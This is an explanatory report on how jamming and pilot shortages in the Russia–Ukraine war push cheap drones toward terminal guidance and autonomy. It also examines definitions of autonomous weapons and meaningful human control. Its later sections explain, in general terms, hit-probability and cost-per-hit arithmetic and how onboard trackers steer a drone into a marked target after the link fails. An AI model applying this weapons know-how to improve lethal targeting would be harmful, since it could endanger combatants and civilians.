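# How combat pressure drives autonomy in cheap drones, and what it shows about human control

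## The drone war in Ukraine and the terms used for autonomy

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and uncrewed aircraft have since taken over much of the work that artillery and infantry once did. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews with soldiers, manufacturers and officials, Molloy attributes 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses and about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to small tactical drones. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies were making roughly 5,000 drones a year. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of the most common type alone.

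A person steers most of these drones by remote control, watching video from the aircraft. During the war, engineers on both sides have moved parts of the pilot's work into onboard software. Soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what to call the result, which matters because the rules that apply often depend on the name.

### Kinds of drone

Reconnaissance drones, many of them consumer quadcopters designed for photography, watch the front and correct artillery fire. Larger fixed-wing drones do the same over longer distances. The FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies, usually straight into the target, while watching its camera feed through goggles. Units also adapt the same frame to drop bombs, scout or relay radio signals, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study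 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Heavy multirotors, which soldiers call night bombers, carry up to 15 kilograms for up to 40 kilometres. Their crews use them to bomb, lay mines, and bring food and ammunition to trenches that trucks can no longer reach.

A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target. Most FPV drones are short-range examples. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia launches in waves at Ukrainian cities and power stations, carries a larger warhead over hundreds of kilometres. Middle-strike drones fall between the two in range and are fixed-wing aircraft that reach roughly 150 miles behind the front. Some one-way drones are loitering munitions, which fly to an area, circle while an operator or the software searches it, and then dive. The best-known example is the Lancet, which Russia uses against Ukrainian artillery. Interceptor drones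 attack other drones. Molloy puts their price at $1,000 to $5,000, while an air-defence missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or several million.

### From consumer drones to machine-chosen targets

In 2022 both armies improvised with consumer drones adapted by volunteers and small workshops, and a pilot's radio link generally held. Then electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam or deceive an enemy's communications and satellite navigation, became effective against these links. Drone makers changed frequencies, and jammers followed. Molloy reports that FPV drones worked mainly on two radio bands in 2023 but spread across a far wider range over the next two years, and that neither army had enough jammers to cover it all. Pilots also moved from analogue video, which anyone nearby with a suitable receiver could watch, to digital links that hop between frequencies.

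Another response to jamming was to control drones through optical fibre instead of by radio, since jammers cannot interrupt a signal inside a cable. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, documented Russian FPV drones that trailed a hair-thin fibre back to the pilot. Ukrainian units had their own a week later. One manufacturer told Molloy that it had already built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. By January 2026 these drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres. The fibre makes them heavier and less agile, and it catches on trees.

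Another way to deal with jamming is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through its final approach to a target a person has already chosen, so the attack can continue after the link fails. By CSIS's count, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 "AI-enhanced" drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year.

Reports of drones attacking targets that no person had selected came last and are few. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024, a claim repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. This is one supplier's account, given at a press event two years later. The evidence is stronger for a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to The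 Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), people chose the site and software chose the exact target.

These reports are hard to reconcile with what specialists were saying at about the same time. CSIS concluded in 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Early in 2026, more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts similarly said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that no weapon in the field combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. Some of the disagreement is about facts that neither army publishes, but much of it comes from people using the same word for several things.

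### Automation, autonomy and the choice of target

An automated system carries out steps that people have programmed. CSIS calls a system autonomous if it can decide how to reach a goal, and the US military adds that it must do so with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. This definition is strict, and CSIS found nothing in Ukraine that met it. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and soldiers and officials there often say "autonomous" when they mean "unmanned". In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. The operation was hardly autonomous, since people steered the machines remotely.

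It is more useful to ask which tasks the software performs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) divides an attack into a sequence of tasks: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting the operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition in. Software can perform some of these tasks while people do the rest. A Ukrainian programmer using the name Jack told Euromaidan Press that the current state was "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance.

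Autonomy in flight therefore doesn't require autonomy in choosing targets, or vice versa. A long-range drone may fly a thousand kilometres over hostile country without a satellite signal or radio contact, correcting for wind, but still only go to the refinery that a planner marked on a map. A landmine has no navigation, but nobody decides who or what will set it off. Most of the ethical and legal argument concerns the choice of target, whereas engineering in Ukraine has mostly gone into navigation, recognition and the final approach.

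Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a drone, vehicle or robot. For example, a drone may recognise a truck through its camera and turn towards it. A decision-support system gathers battlefield data and proposes targets or actions to a commander, which people or other machines then carry out. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that the two should be kept apart because they fail in different ways. The usual worry about decision support is that tired or hurried people will defer to the software, but this does not help in judging a drone that has lost contact with everyone.

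### The American definition and its rivals

Much of the debate starts from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012 and whose current version took effect in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ..." (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they need no more input to attack. The definition has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped "human" before "operator", though an operator in the new text is still a person.

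A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An FPV drone with recognition software can fall into either category, depending on how its crew uses it. If the pilot marks a tank on the screen and then loses the radio link, the software keeps that tank in view and steers the drone into it. The drone is semi-autonomous in this case because a person selected the target. If the crew instead sends the same drone over a stretch of road to attack any tank it recognises, it is an autonomous weapon system, because nobody selected the tank that it hits.

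Target selection can also pass from the pilot to software in mid-flight. If the tank the pilot selected disappears behind a barn and the drone turns towards another one, software has selected the new target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the Directive's original text, requires semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lose communications, they do not engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

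Two parts of the American wording remain unclear. The first is "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis in the US law and policy journal Just Security, considers a swarm sent against a tank formation that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the Directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The second unclear part is the word "can". Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone that could by some measures carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Taken literally, "can" makes such a drone autonomous however its crew uses it. The Just Security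 analysis argues instead that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to permit it. The difference matters a good deal for cheap drones, because a change of settings or orders may be all it takes to let a drone attack without an operator's decision.

There is no generally accepted international definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the proposed definitions into two families. Under what they call the standard view, shared by the United States, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, the only criterion is whether the weapon selects and engages targets by itself. The weapon doesn't need to be intelligent, so a purely mechanical device can qualify. Lundgren and Wood argue that this view is too broad because it includes landmines, missile-interception systems, conceivably a military dog,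 and even a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda.

Other definitions are stricter. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the British government to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon must be an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition settles the legal question in advance, because the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to test new weapons, and no state could properly test one that rewrites itself in the field. The objection goes too far, since Taddeo and Blanchard make self-modification optional, and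 any computer with a memory changes its internal states. But it helps explain why governments and campaigners fight over the wording. A narrow definition lets a state renounce weapons that do not exist, while a broad one could commit it to giving up air defences it has relied on for decades.

In 2026, a UN expert group in Geneva, where talks on the subject have run for more than a decade, arrived at wording that defines only *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. It describes them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by the human operating them. Lundgren and Wood consider even this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone on the ground. They suggest replacing a single definition with a minimal base, to which a treaty, manual or court could add its own conditions.

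### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone watching stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the strike once the weapon is on its way. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones.

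The terms are useful, but they do not show how jamming can change a person's control over a drone during a flight. A person can stay on the loop only while a signal gets through. A crew may launch a drone under supervision and find, a few kilometres out, that they can no longer monitor or stop it, even though its software and orders have not changed. A person's position can also change within a single strike. A pilot who marks a tank is in the loop when choosing it. If the link then drops, the pilot is out of the loop for the remaining seconds and cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls alongside.

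A pilot who studies a clear picture for a minute and one who presses a button after looking at a flickering image for two seconds are both "in the loop", so the term also doesn't indicate the quality of the decision.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to fill that gap. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, brought it into the UN debate in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what it requires in a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation. They start from the premise that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control. They ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place of use, and must be able to exercise judgement and intervene in time.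 Somebody must be accountable afterwards. Much of this happens long before an attack, in design, testing and training, so in their view a whole organisation exercises control, as well as the person at the screen.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, gave a more theoretical account in 2018. They drew on a theory of free will in which people control what they do when their conduct responds to reasons and is genuinely their own. From this they derived two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour must follow the relevant human reasons and facts of the situation, so that it holds fire if a good reason to do so appears. Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

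If the crew of a tank climb out and wave a white cloth, the drone over the road still dives, because its software recognises only the outline of a tank and cannot register the cloth. The law of war forbids attacking people who surrender, so the drone fails the tracking condition, however many officers approved the launch. Failures of tracing can be harder to notice. CSIS reports that soldiers now learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, which helps an army short of trained pilots. But a soldier with half an hour's instruction may have little idea what the recognition software tends to confuse with a tank, and the programmer who does know may never learn where the drone flew.

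This account is attractive because it explains why a person in the loop is sometimes not enough and might, in some narrow setting, not be necessary. But it is hard to apply in practice, because reasonable people differ over which reasons should govern a weapon's behavior, and an inspector has no obvious way to measure whether those reasons do govern it.

In May 2021 the Red Cross proposed rules that are easier to check. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and banning those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target (only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank), on how long the weapon operates, on the area and scale of its use, and on the setting, which should be free of civilians. Tighter limits are meant to help the person who launches the weapon foresee what it will hit, which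 is easier for ten minutes over one kilometre of empty road than for two hours over a district. The Red Cross also wanted human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. Jamming removes that supervision, leaving only the limits on target, time and place to constrain the weapon.

The United States has avoided the phrase, and the Directive instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016, American diplomats explained that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

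### Weapons that selected targets before this war

Militaries had such weapons long before the war in Ukraine. The mine is the oldest and crudest. Lundgren and Wood count it under the standard definition, although the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive did not cover mines. For decades, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The 2012 version allowed weapons of this kind, under human supervision, to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives on their transmissions. Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

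Many governments tolerated the ship's gun and the Harpy because each responded to a narrow kind of target. Few civilian objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile, and an air-defence radar has a distinctive signal. A camera picks up tanks, but also tractors, ambulances, buses and people on foot, and recognition software has to tell them apart through smoke, snow and camouflage. The equipment has also become cheap. The Insider reports that investigators found civilian computer modules costing a few hundred dollars in the wreckage of several Russian drones. Ukrainian firms sell autonomous functions as small add-on units, often no bigger than a bar of soap, that fit many kinds of drone. Recognition software can go into weapons that factories make by the million, far more than the number of guns navies bought to defend their ships.

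## Why jamming and manpower shortages favour autonomy

To hit a target with an FPV drone, a pilot has to bring it to the right area, keep the radio link through the final approach, and steer accurately enough at the end. The chance of a hit is the product of the chances of getting through each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded:

*P(hit) = P(reach) × P(link) × P(aim)*

Suppose a pilot reaches the area on 80 per cent of flights, keeps the link to the end on half of those, and aims well on 60 per cent of the flights that get that far. The overall chance of a hit is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. If software could finish the approach without a link, the second factor would rise from 0.5 to almost 1, and the overall chance would nearly double, to about 48 per cent, even if the software aimed no better than the pilot. The software would not help the 20 per cent of drones that never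 reach the area.

### Where the radio link fails

According to CSIS, Russian units use two kinds of jammer. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or gun within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, while large generator-powered transmitters disrupt signals over much wider areas. A portable jammer works because it is much closer to the drone than the pilot is. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance, so when a drone is 200 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot, the pilot's signal arrives about 2,500 times weaker than the jammer's, if both transmit at the same power. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone takes about nine seconds to cross the last 250 metres, with nobody steering it.

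Jamming near the target lowers P(link). Terminal guidance works well against this because the pilot can choose the target before the drone comes within the jammer's range. Wide-area jamming also lowers P(reach), because the link may fail before the pilot finds a target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* points out that the mission may then fail before the software can take over.

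Hills, buildings and trees also block the signal. A drone high above the fields may have a clear line to its pilot, then lose it while descending towards a vehicle behind a building. The limit that terrain sets on a signal, called the radio horizon, lowers P(link) in the last seconds of an attack, even when nobody is jamming. A Ukrainian drone technician described one such case in an account published by the Pulitzer Center. Two Russian soldiers were hiding in a pipe, and a radio-controlled drone could not reach them because it would have had to fly too low. A drone on a fibre-optic cable flew in and hit them.

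Video delay and moving targets lower P(aim). Operators told CSIS of delays of two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers at the truck on the screen is aiming at a spot it has already left. The pilot has more time to correct when the drone chases the truck from behind than when it approaches head-on, because head-on they close at the sum of their speeds. Software on the drone avoids the delay by working from the camera's current image, but pilots found that it has its own trouble with moving targets.

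### Too few pilots, too few soldiers

FPV drones descend from racing aircraft, which hobbyists built to be agile rather than easy to fly. The pilot must control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. He writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that the basic pilots' course lasted about five weeks, and that most of the pilots he met had not taken it. The drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so pilots relied on their knowledge of the ground and a navigator's spoken directions. Lack of skill can lower all three factors, since a novice is more likely to get lost, hit a power line or miss.

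Pilots are also targets. Ukrainian drones hit about 4,200 Russian operator positions in one month, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief (Pohorilov, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit over 105,000 Russian assets in February*). Pilots are hard to replace. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) said that a Russian drive to recruit students as operators had reached only 16 per cent of its target in four months. That is an opponent's estimate, but it shows why either army would value software that lets a soldier with a day's training do part of a skilled pilot's job.

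Ukrainian officials and officers repeatedly told CSIS that their larger aim was to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines, because Russia has far more people to draw on. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, called for an "Army of Robots" in September 2026.

This aim is a stronger argument for unmanned machines than for autonomous ones. Remote control already keeps an infantryman out of an assault, but each drone still needs a crew, often within reach of enemy drones. Autonomy would save people if it let one crew handle many drones or work from much further back. Terminal guidance alone does neither, since a pilot still flies the drone most of the way, but it does reduce the training pilots need.

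### How much terminal guidance helps

Operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Elsewhere in the same study, CSIS gives a starting range of 10 to 20 per cent and says that autonomous navigation raises it to about 70 to 80 per cent, making strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed". That multiple fits only the top of the starting range. Success rates increase by a factor of 3.5 to 4 from a start of 20 per cent, but by a factor of 7 to 8 from 10 per cent. Highly skilled pilots, who start at 30 to 50 per cent, gain much less, with an increase by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

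CSIS says interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. But companies that sell guidance modules benefit from a high reported hit rate, and this one had already circulated as a forecast. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units were hitting 30 to 50 per cent of targets and new pilots as few as 10 per cent. The official predicted around 80 per cent for drones with AI. CSIS published nearly the same numbers as results eight months later. The forecast may have been accurate, but people may also have been repeating a familiar figure.

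Other counts show lower success rates, though none separates drones with terminal guidance from the rest. Wavell Room (2024), a British military website, reported on 3,917 filmed Russian FPV attacks up to February 2024. About half hit, but only 12 per cent destroyed the target and another 15 per cent damaged it. Crews are more likely to publish footage of successful attacks, so the true rates were probably lower.

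Syrskyi's monthly totals are newer but cruder. For November 2025, Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025) gives 304,000 drone missions and 81,500 targets destroyed or damaged, or 27 targets per 100 missions. For February 2026, Militarnyi's *Syrskyi* (2026) gives 293,800 missions and Pohorilov gives 105,200 targets hit, or 36 per 100. The missions probably include reconnaissance and supply flights, so neither ratio is a success rate, and a change in the mix of flights could explain some of the rise.

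Jajcay's statistics are the most detailed. His team hit the intended target, with a working warhead, on 43 per cent of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent. Unannounced Ukrainian jamming accounted for about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 per cent. On about 10 per cent, the drone hit but the warhead failed to explode. If these categories don't overlap, they leave about 10 per cent for misses, crashes and dead batteries. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference.

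These figures allow a rough test of the claim of 70 to 80 per cent. Leaving out flights lost to jamming or interference, the team succeeded on about 68 per cent of sorties (43 out of every 63). If terminal guidance had saved every drone that the enemy jammed, and those drones had then done as well as the others, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 64 per cent. That is a large improvement, but to reach 70 or 80 per cent the software would also have to aim better than the pilots, and guidance can't prevent failures caused by dud warheads. The figures come from one team in one very active sector, and Jajcay doesn't give the number of sorties.

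### The cost of a hit

The software is cheap enough that even a modest improvement in a drone's chance of hitting its target can justify it. One Ukrainian company's module costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. The table assumes a $500 drone and a $75 module. The average number of drones needed for a hit is one divided by each drone's chance of hitting.

| Case | Cost per drone | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
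|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, top of CSIS range | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | about $3,300 |
| With terminal guidance, as claimed to CSIS | $575 | 75% | 1.3 | about $770 |
| Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | 2.3 | about $1,160 |
| The same team, if software had overcome all enemy jamming | $575 | 64% | 1.6 | about $900 |

Terminal guidance cuts the cost of a hit by more than three-quarters on the CSIS figures and by less than a quarter on Jajcay's. The module pays for itself in either case, because it only has to raise the chance of a hit from 15 per cent to a little over 17 per cent to cover its cost. These averages assume that every attempt has the same chance, but a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next. A hit may also do little damage. Ukrainian operators expect guided drones to land within a "reasonable radius", which may be enough to disable a tank without destroying it.

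Jajcay doubted that FPV drones were worth their low price. A mortar round or a bomb dropped by a reusable drone, each costing less than $100, had already hit most of his team's targets. Fewer than 10% of missions achieved a precise strike that no other weapon could have made. About a quarter of the drones had faults that kept them on the ground, few could see at night, and wind, rain, snow and fog stopped flights. He advised NATO armies to buy mortars first, and higher-quality loitering munitions for the rare jobs that need precision. In a later article, he conceded that mortars struggle against moving vehicles and soldiers in bunkers.

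### Ways to keep a pilot in control

Software is only one way to deal with jamming. Armies can also change frequencies, relay the signal through another aircraft or run a cable to the drone, and all of these leave the pilot in charge until impact.

Changing frequencies helps only until the enemy learns to jam the new one. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War*, the commander of the drone battalion in Ukraine's Azov brigade, call sign Yas, said that once Russian specialists learn to jam a channel, they quickly spread the method through their army. Crowding also limits the use of frequencies. Jajcay says that in busy sectors up to a dozen teams competed for a handful of them, and a crew sometimes waited half an hour to take off.

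A relay aircraft helps get the signal past hills and buildings, but it is one more machine to fly and lose, and it still depends on radio. Satellite links are harder to jam. An analyst told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's loss of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, had changed the drone war because Russia had nothing comparable. But an army that uses such a service depends on a company's willingness to provide it.

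Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable are immune to jamming and radio interference, and the radio horizon does not limit them. The Atlantic Council credits Russian fibre-optic drones with helping to make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025 after seven months of fighting, having lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did.

The cable can catch on trees or tear, and a drone that circles or doubles back may tangle it. In mid-2025, Yas put a working fibre-optic drone's chance of striking its target at about 50 per cent, although a radio-controlled drone's chance of even reaching its target could fall to 30 per cent. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), one crew commander said soldiers had driven under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. A Ukrainian veteran quoted by Ukraine's Arms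 Monitor said a fibre-optic drone was meant for a single precise strike, not for 30 or 40 sorties a day.

Cable doesn't relieve the shortage of pilots, either. Jajcay heard that fibre-optic drones were even harder to fly than radio-controlled ones. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, cited a Ukrainian brigade in the Kharkiv area that saw Russian units still relying mainly on radio because they lacked operators trained to fly fibre-optic drones.

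Price is the other constraint. Yas paid about $1,200 for a drone with up to 10 kilometres of cable, or $2,400 per hit at a 50 per cent success rate. A $500 radio-controlled drone is cheaper per hit unless its chance of success falls below about 21 per cent, so cable makes most economic sense where jamming is heavy. Cable has since become more expensive, with the price of a 50-kilometre spool rising from around $300 to around $2,500 by May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent. That is more than the price of four guided drones in the table.

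Ukraine has kept buying fibre-optic drones despite the price. Its defence ministry received 374,000 through central contracts in 2025, and deliveries in 2026 had reached 92 per cent of that total by April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

The share of strikes made by each method in 2026 is hard to establish, because most published figures count drones rather than strikes, and they conflict. In January, a Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic models made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September they were 70 per cent of the drones used by the National Guard, up from about a fifth. In May, a Ukrainian operator said on television that 90 per cent of the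 Russian drones attacking in Kharkiv region's combat area used fibre (Gwara Media, 2026). StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the shares at 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia, but gives no source.

Some of these differences must come from comparing all drones with attack drones, or one sector with the whole front. The clearest figure for terminal guidance covers a single model, the Hornet, an American-designed middle-strike drone. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. Relays and frequency changes are harder to count, because one flight may use both.

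### The missing revolution of 2025

Fibre-optic control spread quickly partly because machine vision, the software that recognises an image of the target and follows it, worked less well than hoped. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, the software had trouble following moving ones, and crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to use it. The report also described footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

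AI drones also needed more testing and money, and Ukraine was short of investment, computing power and specialists. Fibre-optic drones were simple enough to produce in large numbers straight away.

This assessment came only three months after CSIS reported success rates of 70 to 80 per cent. The two may cover different parts of the same attack. Drones can have a high success rate once the software has locked on even if many never reach that stage, and much of the manufacturer's complaint was about the difficulty of reaching it.

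Bad early experiences also put customers off AI guidance. Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June, according to a developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. A company had begun selling cheap kits without training, and soldiers who set them up badly concluded that guidance did not work. One drone commander said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found it most useful once a target was already burning and easy to see. Some pilots decided the money was better spent on another drone.

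### Changes since Jajcay's service

The technology improved over the following year. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needed improvement.

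Axe (2026) revisited Jajcay's account in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. Axe thought Jajcay had been right to be disillusioned at the time but argued that AI guidance had since "largely solved" the jamming problem, first on FPV drones in 2025 and then on middle-strike drones in 2026. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, which had been sceptical a year earlier, was more cautious, saying in Forbes' *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics* that Ukraine appeared to have a "marginal upper hand" in drone technology.

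Axe's verdict seems too strong for short-range drones. If software had largely solved jamming for FPV crews, the National Guard would have had little reason to move most of its drones to an expensive cable in 2026. His case is stronger for middle-strike drones. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, about three times as far as the longest cables reported in use, so fibre isn't an option at that range. Software also doesn't fix several of the other problems Jajcay describes, including faulty drones, dud warheads and weather too bad to fly in.

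## How a drone navigates and strikes after losing its link

A drone that has lost both its radio link and its satellite signal can still steer by its camera. Terminal guidance uses the camera to steer the drone into a marked object, usually over the last few hundred metres. Visual navigation uses it to estimate the drone's position so it can follow a planned route for tens or hundreds of kilometres. Most FPV drones need only terminal guidance, because a pilot flies them to the target area. A drone that attacks far behind the front may need both.

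### Following a marked object

A Ukrainian company showed CSIS terminal guidance from a pilot's point of view. The pilot found a moving truck in the drone's video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and software took over the flying. One algorithm followed the truck through the video, another controlled the drone, and a neural network kept adjusting the truck's outline.

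The tracking algorithm starts with the part of the image inside the square. In the next frame, it searches near the same spot for the most similar patch, moves the square there, and repeats the search. It doesn't have to search far, because little changes between frames. The tracker in *Learning an Adaptive and View-Invariant Vision Transformer for Real-Time UAV Tracking* (2024) processed 46 frames a second on an embedded computer. At that rate, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves only about 60 centimetres between frames.

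Over several seconds, the truck grows in the picture as the drone approaches, and it may turn and show its side. Many trackers therefore keep updating the stored appearance, which helps them follow a turning truck but makes them less reliable when something else moves in front of it.

The algorithm that flies the drone relies mainly on the square's position in the picture. If the square slides left, the drone turns left. If the target is a moving truck, the drone also has to aim somewhat ahead, or it will end up chasing the truck from behind. Early mistakes matter little because the drone keeps correcting them, and the same error in the picture is smaller in metres at close range. With a camera whose picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, an error of 10 pixels is about 9 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre, but only 45 centimetres at 50 metres.

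The software can do this without identifying the target as a truck. If the pilot marks a bush by mistake, the tracker will follow the bush. Some products add automatic target recognition, which sorts objects into types, but terminal guidance doesn't require it.

### What the pilot can still correct

While the link lasts, the pilot can watch the approach and adjust the aim slightly. On one widely used system, according to CSIS, a slight push on the control stick moves the point of impact, for example towards a less armoured part of a tank. The pilot can also override the software. Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer adjust the aim, mark a different target or call off the attack, and may not find out whether the drone hit.

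Video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows control passing from the pilot to the drone. According to Euromaidan Press, the drone lost its signal several times early in the recording and regained it each time. At 56 seconds, the screen showed that the system was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the drone had locked on and the word on the screen had changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The drone flew the rest of the way without the pilot.

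A drone guided by the software often hits the vehicle but misses the part the pilot chose. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that its system was accurate to about 90 centimetres. A tank is more than three metres wide, so a drone that misses its aim point by that much will probably still hit the tank, but perhaps where the armour is thicker. If the link still works, the pilot can reduce the error with small corrections. A portable jammer can therefore give a tank some protection even when it fails to stop the drone, because it blocks the pilot's corrections over the last 200 to 300 metres, where the pilot has the best view.

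This division of work between pilot and software has changed little. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) compared the function to a camera's autofocus and called it "fairly standard" on Ukrainian FPV drones. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a June 2026 article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, still described pilots flying by hand toward the target and software steering only the last part of the flight.

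### Lock-on range

By early 2025, according to CSIS, onboard software could recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat and from up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The earlier figure was 300 metres. CSIS also gives 2 kilometres as the maximum range for locking on, although following a small grey patch takes less detail than recognising it as a tank. But the pilot has to make out the tank before marking it, so the useful range also depends on video quality.

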